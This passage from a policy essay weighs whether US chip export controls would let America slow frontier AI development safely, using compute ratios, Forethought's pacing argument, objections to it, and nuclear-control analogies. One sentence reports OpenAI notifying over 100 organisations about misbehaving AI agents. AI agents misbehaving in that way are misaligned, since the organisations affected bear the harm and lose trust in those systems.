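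| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output stays weak | 2030, if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Without the strict policy, the 2027 ratio would be about 6 to 1, so strict controls would roughly halve the compute available to Chinese companies that year. By 2030, China's own factories would matter more than American policy. Rhodium considers an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two most likely, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation.

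### How denial changes a slowdown

The earlier formula for how long a lead lasts assumed that the rival could move as fast as the leader used to. Leaving copying aside, suppose chip controls hold the rival to a fraction r of that speed and the leader slows to a fraction f of it. The leader then stays ahead for L ÷ (r − f) months, where L is its lead in months. If f is at least r, the rival never catches up.

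Without controls, the leader delayed the frontier by the same total amount by the time the rival caught up, whether it stopped or slowed gently. A gentle slowdown causes a much longer delay when controls are in place. The table shows the delay in months when the leader starts six months ahead.

| Leader's speed | Rival at full speed (r = 1) | Rival at 75% (r = 0.75) | Rival at 60% (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
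| Full stop (f = 0) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Half speed (f = 0.5) | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 70% speed (f = 0.7) | 6 | 36 | No catch-up |

Chip controls work much better alongside a slowdown than alongside a pause. A leader that stops completely gains little from denying its rival chips, because even a rival short of chips passes it within a year, whereas a leader that slows to slightly below its rival's pace can keep going for years.

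TSMC can make only a limited number of chips. If American companies bought fewer during a slowdown, TSMC could sell the spare capacity to someone else, and the slowdown would speed up a rival. Export controls prevent this. American companies could also keep buying chips and use them to serve customers, as Larsen and Dean propose.

### Forethought's case that America can afford pacing

The fullest argument that compute would let the US slow down without too much risk to its national security is *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines how it would affect national security.

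Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its compute lead of about 9 to 1, worth several years, rather than its research lead of a few months. American compute is spread over more companies, so a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' models are equally capable.

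That conversion makes research speed roughly proportional to the square root of compute, so we can estimate how much pacing would slow an American company. It could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own compute (1 ÷ 3.5), running at about 53% of its full speed. With twice the Chinese company's research compute, it would run at about 75% of full speed and its lead would still grow. It could use the rest of its compute for safety, security and customers.

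By the same rule, it is hard to slow a rival by denying it chips. Halving China's compute, as Rhodium expects strict controls to do in 2027, would cut its research speed by only about 30%. Halving its research speed would require cutting its compute by almost three quarters.

Parrack's second argument is that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If the United States had nine units of compute to China's one, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This counts American research only once, although several American companies compete. If three companies each spent as much on research as all of China, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

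Pacing might also slow a company less than it seems to. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier company might avoid such setbacks, and it would have time to protect its models from spies. But the cancelled release probably delayed OpenAI by only about a month, and avoiding setbacks of that size would make up for only a slight slowdown.

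### Where Forethought's argument is weak

Parrack calls the analysis preliminary and raises three objections: China might pool its compute, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

China could weaken this leverage most by pooling its developers' compute. The leading American developer has a 3.5 to 1 advantage over a single Chinese developer. If China's government merged three developers of that size, the combined project would have 86% as much compute as the American leader, and the American advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.1 times. China's leaders could order such a merger faster than an American president could. RAND points out that even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with far less total compute can therefore still carry out one large training run.

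The estimate of research speed is also hard to reconcile with the record. If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should be growing quickly. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months, and the Hoover article estimates a gap of six to nine months for November 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) predicted in July 2025 that the gap would widen as chip controls took hold, and this may be starting to happen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But nine months is well within the range of earlier estimates.

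The steady gap has at least three possible explanations. Chinese companies may use their chips better than Parrack assumes. They may make up for slower research by copying, in which case an American slowdown would slow them too. Or compute may only now be starting to matter this much, as AI models do more of the research. Of these, only the first would defeat Parrack's argument.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest how to find out which is right. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other American sources. The first part shows roughly how fast China could go if American companies slowed down and closed the leaks. Nobody has measured it well.

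Parrack writes that nine times the compute would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. That would help, but nobody knows how many defenders it takes to match one attacker. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect thousands of systems, many of them in hospitals and small firms that install updates late.

### Are chips another plutonium?

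Kahn and Horowitz think controlling compute cannot give the leverage over AI that controlling nuclear materials gave over the bomb. An export cartel works only if it controls something that others cannot get without it. They argue that bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent, because chips can be smuggled and Chinese companies will eventually learn to make their own. Export controls speed up that learning by giving those companies a protected market. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and many users can manage with open-weight models that run on modest hardware.

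Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Uranium ore is common, and the hard part is building the plant that turns it into bomb material. States also got around the nuclear suppliers' controls. South Africa enriched its own uranium after the United States stopped supplying fuel for its research reactor, and Pakistan bought enrichment equipment from European firms. Chips are easier to control than enrichment when judged by the number of suppliers, since only one company sells the most advanced lithography machines.

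Leaks also matter less for chips than for nuclear material. One theft of enough uranium for a bomb could create a nuclear power, but smuggling 1% of the world's AI chips into China adds only 1% of the world's compute to China's supply. A frontier developer needs better chips every year, whereas a bomb-maker can stop buying once it has enough material.

The point about algorithms is stronger, but it applies to some aims more than others. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute could match the results of the leader's present training runs in two years, so controls cannot keep a rival below a fixed level of capability for long. But the leader benefits from the same improvements, so they do not by themselves remove its lead over the rival, which is all a country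 that is pacing needs.

Control of chips cannot limit the spread of existing models either, because anyone who can rent an American chip can run a Chinese open-weight model on it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, observes that American-built infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to reach customers.

Kahn and Horowitz accept that controls give the country imposing them a window before competitors catch up, and say the question is how to use it. A slowdown may need only a few years. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial acceleration of AI in 2027 and 2028, when it thinks SMIC will still be behind. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.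 The window is probably long enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but too short if Lifland is right that alignment needs many years.

### Who could use this leverage

Only the United States could both slow a large share of frontier research and limit a rival's compute, and even it needs help from other governments. If the Netherlands let ASML sell its best machines to China, or Taiwan let TSMC serve Chinese AI companies freely, that could undo much of the American policy over time.

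Countries that control one link in the chip supply chain have leverage over the leader in theory, but it would be very hard to use. The Netherlands has no frontier developer to slow, but under American pressure it has withheld a licence since 2019 for ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. It could in principle withhold them from everyone, which would slow the whole world's AI development a few years later. South Korea could do something similar with memory, and Taiwan could do it much faster with chips. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, and each of these countries would give up a large part of its exports.

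Britain, France and Canada have AI researchers but no comparable chokepoint. If they slowed their own work, they, like Sweden, could set an example but not hold anyone back. They might still have some influence as hosts of data centres, since they can decide who uses the chips on their territory.

A single AI company has even less control. Anthropic cannot stop Nvidia from selling chips to OpenAI or Meta, and if it cancelled its own orders, its competitors could buy those chips. It can refuse to sell access to its models, and it can lobby. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues for tighter export controls and writes that a secure American lead in compute would make it easier to engage China on safety. Those controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Google is a partial exception, because it designs AI chips and rents them to other developers, including Anthropic.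 It could refuse to rent them to a less careful competitor, but that competitor could go to Nvidia. If Google and Nvidia agreed to refuse together, they would risk breaking competition law.

### Is it still unilateral restraint?

An American slowdown backed by chip controls would be unilateral in that the United States would not wait for China to slow first. But when Sweden, South Africa and Nixon renounced weapons, they left their rivals free to choose whether to follow. Under chip controls, China would slow down partly because it had no choice, and it could reasonably call the policy an attempt to contain it. The slowdown would therefore lack much of what made the weapons renunciations persuasive as gestures.

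According to Rhodium, Anthropic and other advocates of chip controls argue that if self-improving AI is as powerful as they believe, the United States can safely pace its own development only if something also slows China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others reply that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner, and that America would do better to keep it dependent on American chips. If they are right, denying China chips makes a short slowdown safer but a later one riskier.

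Chips could also be a bargaining tool. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's access to chips to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would be coercive bargaining rather than unilateral restraint. A country that trades its chip controls for a promise to slow down also gives up the protection it would need if the promise were broken.

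In one nuclear case, the United States held back a technology at home while trying to keep it from other countries. In April 1977 Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel in the United States, partly to persuade other countries not to separate plutonium. The next year Congress tightened the conditions on American nuclear exports. France, Britain and Japan kept reprocessing in their own plants. Withholding the technology worked better on countries that still needed a supplier. Under American pressure, France dropped plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea did not build a bomb, but Pakistan switched to enriched uranium and probably could have built one by the late 1980s.
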